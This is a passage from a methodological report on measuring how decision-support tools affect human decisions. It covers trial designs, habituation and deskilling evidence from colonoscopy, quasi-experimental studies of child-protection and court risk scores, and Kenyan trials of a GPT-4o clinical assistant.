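To measure habituation, a trial needs to compare experienced users with people who first get the tool at the same late stage, because the tool's immediate effect can also change over time. Suppose the alert's benefit falls from 6 points in January to 1 in December. If nurses who first get it in December gain 2 points, habituation accounts for 1 point of the fall. The other 4 points have some other cause. For example, the mix of patients may have changed, or nurses may have become better at the job without the alert.

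### The stepped double wedge design

To measure all four effects, a trial needs people with each kind of history at the same time. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, staff or offices start using a tool at different, randomly chosen times. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that start with the tool and lose it at different times, and two groups that never change. They call this a stepped double wedge. Here is a version with four periods and 80 staff, divided roughly according to their formula for limiting the largest likely error:

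| Group | Staff | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 12 | On | On | On | On |
| Stops in period 4 | 8 | On | On | On | Off |
| Stops in period 3 | 7 | On | On | Off | Off |
| Stops in period 2 | 7 | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Starts in period 2 | 10 | Off | On | On | On |
| Starts in period 3 | 10 | Off | Off | On | On |
| Starts in period 4 | 12 | Off | Off | Off | On |
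| Always off | 14 | Off | Off | Off | Off |

In period 3, 20 people have had the tool throughout (the always-on group and those who will stop in period 4). Another 26 have never had it (the always-off group and those who will start in period 4). The comparisons for that period are:

- global effect: the 20 who have always had it minus the 26 who never have
- immediate effect: the 10 who have just started minus the 26
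- habituation effect: the 20 minus the 10 who have just started
- skilling effect: the 7 who have just lost it minus the 26.

If average accuracy is 71% for the 20, 70% for the 26, 76% for those who have just started and 67% for those who have just stopped, the global, immediate and habituation effects are the same as in the nurses' example. The skilling effect is −3 points, so staff who lost the alert would be less accurate than if they had never had it.

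Study periods should be short. If each lasts three months, staff counted as new to the alert may already be tired of it by the end of their first period, and the estimate of the immediate effect will then include some habituation.

The main drawback is lower precision. By period 4, the estimate of the global effect uses only the 26 people in the always-on and always-off groups, so its confidence interval is about 1.8 times as wide as in a simple trial with 40 staff in each group. The immediate effect is hard to measure too. Even if everyone made 100 decisions in period 3, and 5% of the variation came from differences between people, the 95% confidence interval for a 6-point effect would run from about −2 to 14 points. Averaging over several periods would narrow it somewhat.

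Randomising by case can give a better estimate of the global effect, despite its bias, because it is much more precise. When Wang and Baiocchi simulated growing deference, their design had a smaller overall error than randomising by case only with more than about 175 users if habits changed strongly, and more than about 3,700 if they changed weakly. For alert fatigue, their design needed more than 5,800 users to do better, even in the strongest case they tried. But randomising by case cannot separate the other three effects without strong assumptions about how people behave.

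A smaller agency could use two periods. With 80 staff, it could assign 20 to have the tool throughout, 20 to never have it, 20 to start using it halfway through and 20 to stop halfway through. It would then estimate each effect in the second period by comparing two groups of 20, and the interval for the global effect would be only about 1.4 times as wide as in the simple trial. The agency would learn the effects at only one point in time, but that may be enough to show whether practice matters.

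Staff may also influence each other, as in other trials that randomise by person. If experienced users tell colleagues who are about to start that the alert is usually wrong, those colleagues may ignore it from the first day.

### How rarely trials measure these changes

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 and found 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions. Only 51 of these (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or carried over after users lost access to the tool, although every trial included people who used the tool more than once.

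The count is approximate. An AI research tool called Elicit did the search and screening, and Wang then checked by hand what it extracted. She corrected its answer on repeated use 36 times, so a second human reviewer might have changed a few more. Such changes are unlikely to affect the conclusion that most trials do not address repeated use.

Many of the trials were poorly suited to measuring how effects change as users get used to a tool. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. A caseworker can make that many in a week or two. A busy nurse might get 28 alerts in a morning, and may lose patience with them much sooner or much later than that.

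### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Users who rely on a tool may do worse without it, which matters when the tool goes down or an agency withdraws it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of this in clinicians in only one study, of doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and the usual measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

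Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for marking possible growths on the screen. After that, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

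| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier months are a fair baseline, the skilling effect was about −6 points and the global effect about −3, although the global effect could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the days with and without the software would have found that it raised detection by 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit because using it had made doctors worse at examinations without it.

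However, the earlier months may not be a fair baseline. The study was observational, and nobody randomised which doctors or centres got the software. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had started to hurry.

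The patients changed too. More of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but the group was also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The adjustment could not correct for differences the researchers hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in detections. The share of examinations in which they found adenomas fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. For the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The software may have affected the women more, or their first figure may have been high by chance and then returned to normal. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

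Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A laboratory experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. That is possible, but the Polish study did not measure where doctors directed their attention. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle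 the question.

### The Norwegian follow-up

A later study did not find a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

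| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of more than 4 points almost vanished when the researchers accounted for differences between doctors. Those who had found the most polyps at the start did most of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

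This is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland is possible. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have masked a loss. Three of them also did no more than 25 examinations each after the software was removed. A group of similar doctors who never had the software would have shown how much the inexperienced doctors would have improved without it, which is the purpose of the always-off group in a stepped double wedge.

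The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors in different situations and used different measures. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. If so, a hospital should worry more about the system failing for a morning than about withdrawing it for good. The measures differed in that a doctor who started to miss tiny adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one.

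Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after the software was introduced. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, though, and this could hide a loss of skill from using the software.

None of this evidence covers people who learn the job with a tool from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

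## Learning from launches, rule changes and technical limits

Many agencies have already given the tool to everyone or cannot run a trial, so they can only compare decisions before and after the launch, as the Polish colonoscopy study did. Allegheny County DHS decided against a trial of its screening tool, mainly for practical reasons. An agency can still learn from a launch if it finds cases that show what staff would have done without the tool.

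### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that gets the tool with the change over the same period in a group that doesn't:

effect = (tool group after − tool group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose one office starts using a screening tool in January and a second office carries on as before.

| Share of reports investigated | Before | After | Change |
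|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the tool | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Office without it | 35% | 38% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Looking only at the first office would have given an estimate of 6 points, and comparing the two offices after the launch would have given 8.

The key assumption is that without the tool both offices would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. The offices don't have to start at the same level. The agency can check this assumption by repeating the calculation for earlier years, when neither office had the tool and the result should be close to zero. If the gap between the offices changed by 3 or 4 points in most of those years, an estimated effect of 3 points is weak evidence that the tool made a difference. This check can't detect a change that affected only one office in January, such as the arrival of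 a stricter manager.

### Extending an old trend

An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The analyst fits a line to the monthly figures before the launch, extends it, and measures how far the later figures are from it:

outcome = *a* + *b* × (months since the start) + *c* × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the launch)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* the old monthly trend, *c* the jump at the launch and *d* the change in the trend afterwards. The effect after *k* months is *c* + *dk*. If *c* is 6 points and *d* is −0.5 points a month, the effect falls to zero after 12 months.

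Comparing results after the launch with the earlier trend shows the tool's effect only if that trend would have continued and nothing else changed abruptly at the same time. The agency should therefore list every other rule, form and staffing change around the launch date. It can also run the same comparison on cases that the tool could not affect. If the results for those cases jump too, the tool is probably not the cause.

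### Comparing cases near a threshold

When a tool attaches a label or default to scores above a threshold, an analyst can compare cases just above the threshold with those just below, a method called regression discontinuity. In Allegheny County, for example, an eligible household gets only a number at a score of 17 but a default of "screen in" at 18. Households with these two scores differ little in risk, so a sudden jump in investigations between 17 and 18 is probably due to the label and the default.

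The share investigated usually rises with the score anyway, so the analyst fits one line below the threshold and another above it, and measures the gap between them at the threshold. If the share normally rises by 2 percentage points with each extra point of score, but goes from 50% at a score of 17 to 60% at 18, about 8 of those 10 percentage points come from crossing the threshold.

Comparing cases just below and just above the threshold assumes that nothing else changes there and that nobody can push cases across it. A screener who saw a score of 17 and wanted an investigation might add a relative with a long record to the household and run the tool again. Unusually few 17s and unusually many 18s would be a warning sign. The analyst should also check whether facts that staff can't alter, such as the children's ages, are similar on both sides of the threshold. The result applies only near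 the threshold, and it measures the effect of the label, not the score, because staff see some output on both sides.

### A county where only morning teams could see the score

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a technical limit that closely resembled an experiment. In December 2021, a large, unnamed county in the western United States launched a 1-to-20 risk score for child-protection reports. Because of a constraint in its case-management system, the county could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. In each session, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four reports.

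The full dataset has about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each of them one child on one report. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports, had no such effect at higher risk, and mattered less as time went on. Their most fully adjusted estimates, in percentage points, are these:

| Risk category | Change in share investigated when the score was available | Change when the supervisor consulted it |
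|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

The middle column is the fairer test because the software determined when the score was available. Supervisors chose when to consult it, and may have done so in cases that already differed from the rest. The fall for low-risk reports is much smaller in the middle column, and the estimates are imprecise. For very-low-risk reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 1.

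Haim and Vaithianathan also report that low-risk families who were not screened out became more likely to get an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation, but this finding depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the simplest comparison by risk category, consulting the score was associated with a 16 percentage point lower rate of formal investigation for low-risk reports and a 2 point higher rate of informal assessment. After full adjustment, the rate of formal investigation was only about 1 point lower, and the rate of informal assessment was 8 points lower.

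The biggest problem is that nobody knows how morning and afternoon teams differed before the launch. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which needs figures for both groups before and after the launch. But Haim and Vaithianathan say in their limitations that unreliable timestamps stopped them from separating morning and afternoon sessions before the launch, which made that design impossible. They had only the figures from after the launch, when morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%. That difference is in the opposite direction from the main result.

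Suppose that before the launch, morning teams had investigated 52% and afternoon teams 37%. The tool would then have lowered the morning rate by 4 points. If morning teams had investigated 44%, the tool would have raised their rate by 4 points. Adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the type of allegation helps, but it can't replace the missing pre-launch rates. The regressions behind the table also use far fewer than 130,000 observations, with about 22,800 for the middle column and 6,845 for the last.

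The morning and afternoon sessions probably differed. Staff chose the sessions that suited them, and on quieter days morning teams could pass reports they had no time for to the afternoon. Average scores were the same, but the afternoon had slightly more families with very high or very low scores. Staff who worked in both sessions could also use what they had learned from the morning's scores in the afternoon.

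It is plausible that the score's effect faded, but this is hard to judge because the paper has no table of effects by month. Supervisors consulted the score more often over time, even as its apparent effect shrank. Perhaps they had already learned from it, or they opened it as a formality. Haim and Vaithianathan also suggest that the model may have become less accurate after the pandemic. The study can't show whether habituation explains any of this.

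They also tried the threshold design, because the screen showed each risk category in its own colour. Most of the four boundaries showed no effect. Crossing from high to very high (orange to red) led to more investigations, as one might expect, but crossing from very low to low led to fewer. With four boundaries and more than one outcome, one or two chance results would not be surprising.

Vaithianathan's research centre builds tools of this kind, so she had an interest in a good result. The paper recommends that agencies consider ways to make staff rely more on such scores. But its estimates are modest, and its limitations section describes the fault in the timestamps.

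### Two studies of the Allegheny launch

Allegheny County commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University in early 2016, before the tool went live. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used an interrupted time series analysis of monthly records from August 2013 to May 2018. They measured the share of investigated children for whom the county took further action or who were reported again within two months. They treated a high share as a sign that screeners were choosing the right families to investigate.

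That share jumped by 10.2 percentage points at the launch (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.2). It then fell faster than before, by about 0.5 points a month instead of 0.2, though the difference between the two slopes could be due to chance. Their fitted lines imply roughly these figures:

| Month | If the old trend had continued | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 41% | 51% | 10 points |
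| March 2018 | 38% | 44% | 6 points |

The share averaged 43% in the 19 months before the launch, only one point below the last fitted figure. Most of the remaining 6-point effect therefore depends on assuming that the share would have kept falling without the tool. If it would have levelled off instead, the improvement had almost disappeared within 16 months.

At about the same time, the county also stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for every household with a child aged 4 to 6, and it gave call screeners a larger role in recommending decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore credit the tool "and associated policies" with the result. The change to home visits is an unlikely explanation, because their figures show jumps of 13.4 points for children aged 7 to 12 and 11.8 for teenagers, and the change didn't directly affect either group. But the screeners' larger role applied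 to children of every age, so the time series can't separate its effect from the tool's.

They also left out August to November 2016, when the tool produced no score if the county had no earlier record of any child on the report, even if it had a lot of information about the adults. Newborn babies often had no such record, so the cases with scores were not a fair sample.

The later study, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), used difference-in-differences on 91,203 reports from 2010 to 2020 to test whether the gap between Black and white children had changed. Unusually, the tool scored the comparison group too, so the method shows whether the launch affected one group more than the other, but not the tool's overall effect on either.

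Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.4). Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap started at 5.9 points and narrowed by 2.7.

The two studies seem to disagree, because Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that there were no large or consistent differences by race. But their own unadjusted averages show much the same pattern:

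| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated, before | 53.1% | 43.7% | 9.4 points |
| Investigated, after | 50.3% | 42.9% | 7.4 points |
| Further action or new report, before | 47.3% | 39.3% | 8.0 points |
| Further action or new report, after | 47.5% | 46.4% | 1.1 points |

The last two rows cover investigated children only. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that screeners had become more accurate for white children but hardly more accurate for Black children, so on their measure the benefit was unequal. The same rows are good news if the measure is whether the two groups' outcomes became more alike. The first study ends in May 2018 and covers only the first version of the tool, while the second includes two later versions.

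Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at what happened after an investigation began. Investigators never see the score, so the tool could affect their findings only by changing which families screeners sent them. The racial gap in the share of investigated reports that led to an open case narrowed by 5.2 points, and the gap in removals within three months narrowed by 3.1 points.

They used a third comparison to check whether something else had caused this. Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate certain abuse allegations whatever the score, so the tool could not affect who was investigated in those cases. The racial gap in case openings among them barely changed after the launch. Subtracting that change from the change in discretionary cases, a method called triple difference, left a narrowing of 5.6 points for case openings and 3.1 for removals. A general change in how investigators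 treated Black and white families is therefore an unlikely cause, but the comparison doesn't rule out a change that applied only to discretionary reports, such as the screeners' new role.

A gap can also narrow without helping anyone. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap in investigations shrank by 8.8 points from about 10.6, apparently because screeners investigated more white families. Removals fell among investigated Black children, which might mean the county reached their families early enough to help them at home. Or the tool may have flagged Black families whose children were in little danger and whom screeners would otherwise have left alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues raise both possibilities but do not say whether the change was good for children.

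Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this and say that nobody commissioned the analysis. The independent evaluation's averages support their result, showing a similar narrowing in investigations, although Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, described earlier, show a smaller one.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

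Courts often introduce risk scores through a change in the law, so researchers can compare decisions made before and after it. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's 2018 article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that judges changed how they set bail, but that releases rose only slightly and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

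In Alex Albright's Kentucky study, described earlier, judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. Judges also responded differently to the same rating depending on the defendant's race. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, this widened the racial gap in who got bail without putting up money.

Differences between counties can widen a statewide racial gap in release even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Take two counties with 1,000 defendants each. In the first, 900 are white and 100 black, and judges follow the tool, which raises release by 10 points for everyone. In the second, 100 are white and 900 black, and judges mostly ignore the tool, so release rises by only 2 points for everyone. Statewide, release rises by 9.2 points for white defendants and 2.8 for black defendants. A researcher can check for this by comparing black and white defendants within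 each county. The remedy would also differ from one for unequal treatment, because only the second county's judges would need to change, and they would need a reason to use the tool.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response but often and systematically departed from the recommendations. The 2019 version reports longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

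The two shifts in sentencing largely cancelled out. Imprisonment did not fall overall, although judges had been told explicitly that the tool was meant to reduce it, according to an abstract for a talk by Stevenson (Harvard Data Science Initiative, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021). As in Dane County, outcomes changed for individuals even though the total hardly moved.

The clearest pattern in the departures was that judges were lenient with young defendants, even though their risk of reoffending was high. The tool predicted only reoffending, but the judges also had to weigh blame. Many judges think youth makes a person less to blame, even though it raises the chance of another offence, so a researcher who counted each of these departures as a mistake would misunderstand what the judges were doing.

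The 2021 abstract describes racial disparities in the Virginia scores, but Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise the study as finding no evidence that the tool affected racial disparities in sentencing. Both can be true because an unequal score need not widen the gap in sentences if judges' earlier decisions were about as unequal, or if judges give the score little weight. Virginia could not have predicted the effect on sentences from racial differences in the scores alone. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on both states, likewise argue that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

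### What these designs and randomised trials can each support

| Design | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The effect of showing the output in the trial's cases | Staff may see it in only some cases, and small groups give imprecise results |
| Difference-in-differences | The effect of a launch on one group compared with another | Something else that happens to only one group |
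| Interrupted time series | The size of a jump at the launch and how long it lasts | Other changes at the same date, or an old trend that would have ended anyway |
| Threshold comparison | The effect of a label or default close to the cut-off | Staff who move cases across it |

A randomised trial is much better for establishing whether the output itself caused a change. In Larimer County, the same rules and managers applied to families with and without a displayed score, so a new policy introduced mid-trial would have affected both groups. The Allegheny evaluators could not have separated the tool's effect from that of the screeners' new role, however much data they had, because both were introduced at the same time.

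Launch studies have the advantage of size. Rittenhouse and colleagues could detect a 2-point change in a racial gap because they had more than 90,000 reports. The Larimer trial's estimate for Black children was far larger, but it was much less certain because the trial included few of them.

A launch also lets researchers study the tool as an agency uses it, with staff seeing the output in every case. They can follow the staff for years, which is how Stevenson and Doleac noticed that Virginia's judges were using the scores less. But over a longer follow-up, more other things change too. The signs that the tools' influence faded in Kentucky, Virginia, Allegheny and the unnamed county are more persuasive together than alone, although none of these studies can show how much of the fading was due to habit.

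The designs also answer different questions about the same tool. A county that wants to know whether the score helps its screeners should randomise who sees it. If it wants to know the effect of the "screen in" default but won't withhold that default from high-scoring families, the threshold comparison may be the only option.

With little extra effort, agencies can learn much more from a launch by starting offices at different times, in random order if possible, and storing hidden scores for at least a year beforehand. Haim and Vaithianathan could have obtained their two missing numbers from accurate session times. If Allegheny had changed its home-visit rule and its screeners' role six months before or after introducing the tool, the evaluators could have looked for jumps at separate dates.

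## Correcting problems in display, training and procedure

Managers often respond to problems found in testing with more training, which helps only if staff lack knowledge or skill. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians in Kenya who left many urgent computer alerts unresolved. The clinicians might have disagreed with the alerts, closed them unread or never seen them. Managers who watched them work found that the software was often too slow to give its advice in time, which more training would not have fixed.

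An agency should therefore look for the cause before it chooses a correction. This table suggests where to start:

| Finding | Likely cause | First correction | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff misread the output | The label or scale suggests the wrong meaning | Replace the number with a plain statement of what it predicts | Give the comprehension test to staff who haven't taken it before |
| Staff ignore the output | It comes too late or too often, or tells them nothing new | Show it earlier or less often | Compare decisions with the output shown and hidden |
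| Staff follow wrong outputs | They see the output before they know the case | Have them record a provisional decision first | Insert test cases with right and wrong outputs |
| Staff follow outputs more for one group than another | They judge the groups differently, or offices that serve different groups use the tool differently | Provisional decisions in the first case, the same procedure in every office in the second | Compare overrides by group, at the same score and within each office |
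| Decisions change but outcomes don't improve | The decision does little for the people it concerns | Change the service or action that follows the decision | Run a new trial that measures outcomes |

Training best suits the first finding, and even there it may do little. Caseworkers in Douglas County had three hours of training, and some still didn't know what the scores meant. Training also does little to protect people from wrong outputs. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in using AI and still did much worse when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

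More training is the wrong response to the last finding, because staff have already changed their decisions. If cash bail changes as few people's behaviour as the Dane County researchers estimated, training judges there to follow the printout more closely would cost more people money and prevent few new arrests. Text reminders about court dates might achieve more. But the agency should first check that its trial was large enough to detect a realistic improvement, because outcomes that seem unchanged may just be hard to measure.

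### Corrections tested in the laboratory

Having users record a provisional decision before they see the output gives them a view of their own to compare with it. In Green and Chen's second online experiment, this slightly improved people's predictions and reduced a racial gap in how much the score influenced them. But it could further reduce the influence of an output that users already ignore. The contrast between Douglas County, where teams decided first, and Larimer County, where they saw the score early, may suggest this, though the counties differed in other ways. An agency should probably use this correction only for staff who trust a tool too much.

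Showing uncertainty is meant to tell users which outputs to check. Physicians did better in the trial that added accuracy figures and traffic-light ratings to ChatGPT's advice, but the trial can't establish which of the two helped. Such ratings work only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the tool marks 10 outputs as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones. Users who check only the marked outputs will find those 8 errors but miss the other 12, which look safe because they are unmarked.

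In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback on outcomes, which should help users learn when to trust a tool, removed nearly all of the score's benefit for predictions about defendants. One person's outcome is little evidence of whether a 30% risk estimate was correct. A monthly summary, such as how many of the last 200 people with a given score missed court, might work better, though the experiment didn't test one. Hotline screeners would also learn far more about families they sent for investigation than about those they didn't.

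An agency can also show the output only in cases where it helps. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an online experiment in which people made 25 decisions in an invented hiring task, with recommendations from different algorithms assigned at random. The best-performing algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow recommendations only when they are unsure. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper, proposes withholding information when the algorithm is least certain of the right decision. Together, these papers suggest showing the output when the user is unsure and the tool is fairly confident. An agency could ask users for a provisional decision and how sure they are of it. Statistical rules for choosing which cases to show the output in, like those tried on the Dane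 County data, need much more data than most agencies have.

### Evidence from live use

Relabelling replaces a number that people misread with a statement they can use. Instead of "8", the Douglas County screen could have shown staff that the authorities remove fewer than 5 in 100 children with this score within two years. Adding an explanation beside a familiar number may not be enough, since the screen already included a chart of removal rates and it never came up in caseworkers' discussions.

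Showing fewer alerts is meant to keep users' attention for the important ones. There is a lot of research on computerised alerts, but *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that most studies didn't meet its quality criteria. Only 2 of the 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes. If a hospital cuts its alerts in spring and finds fewer errors in summer, the drop may only be due to the end of the winter rush.

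A second reader may catch mistakes that the first missed, particularly if the second reader decides before seeing the first reader's answer. But two competent people often disagree. Korom and colleagues had pairs of doctors independently rate the records of 1,387 patient visits. Their agreement on whether there was a meaningful error in treatment was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An agency that adds a second reader therefore also needs a way to settle disagreements. It shouldn't send only overrides to the second reader, because staff could then avoid the extra scrutiny by agreeing with the tool.

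### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes.

Clinicians had to ask the 2024 version for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, and warned that overconfident clinicians may not ask. Penda then introduced a version that automatically reviewed the notes whenever a clinician finished a section, such as the diagnosis. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician could open, or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge but could overrule.

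Penda's early design showed nothing when the notes were fine, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added a green tick for those cases. It had also tried running the checks when patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, at 15 clinics. The visits in the two groups add up to 39,579, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

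At first, the alerts made little difference. Clinicians with the tool left at least one red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. It then made several changes:

- It sped up the software, so that responses took under three seconds on average.
- It stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have, or for details of patients' history that they didn't normally collect.
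- It coached clinicians to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.
- It appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to help others use the tool.
- It told clinicians how often they left alerts red and how they ranked among their peers.

The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

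To measure errors, 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the reductions in errors, compared with clinicians who didn't have it:

| Type of error | First month | Main period, from 1 March (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
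| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The main-period results imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

Korom and colleagues credit the larger effect after February to Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. That is plausible, but nobody randomised those efforts, and clinicians had also had more practice by then. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the increase in the treatment effect, from 4% to 13%, was not quite statistically significant. Even if the increase was real, the study can't separate the effect of faster software from that of coaching or rankings.

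The doctors also judged only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, and the largest improvement was in recording patients' histories, so some of the apparent gain may reflect better record-keeping. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Only about 39% of patients answered calls eight days after the visit. In those calls, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

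OpenAI funded the study, helped with the analysis and the report, and chose the doctors who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the results, but a company with an interest in the product should not choose the raters.

### The trial that followed

A more independent trial of AI Consult began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the study.

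Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 of the visits and judged diagnoses and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% of the other patients.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the split of patients between the two groups varied by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the adjusted 23% decrease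 in treatment failures and rightly adds that it was not statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

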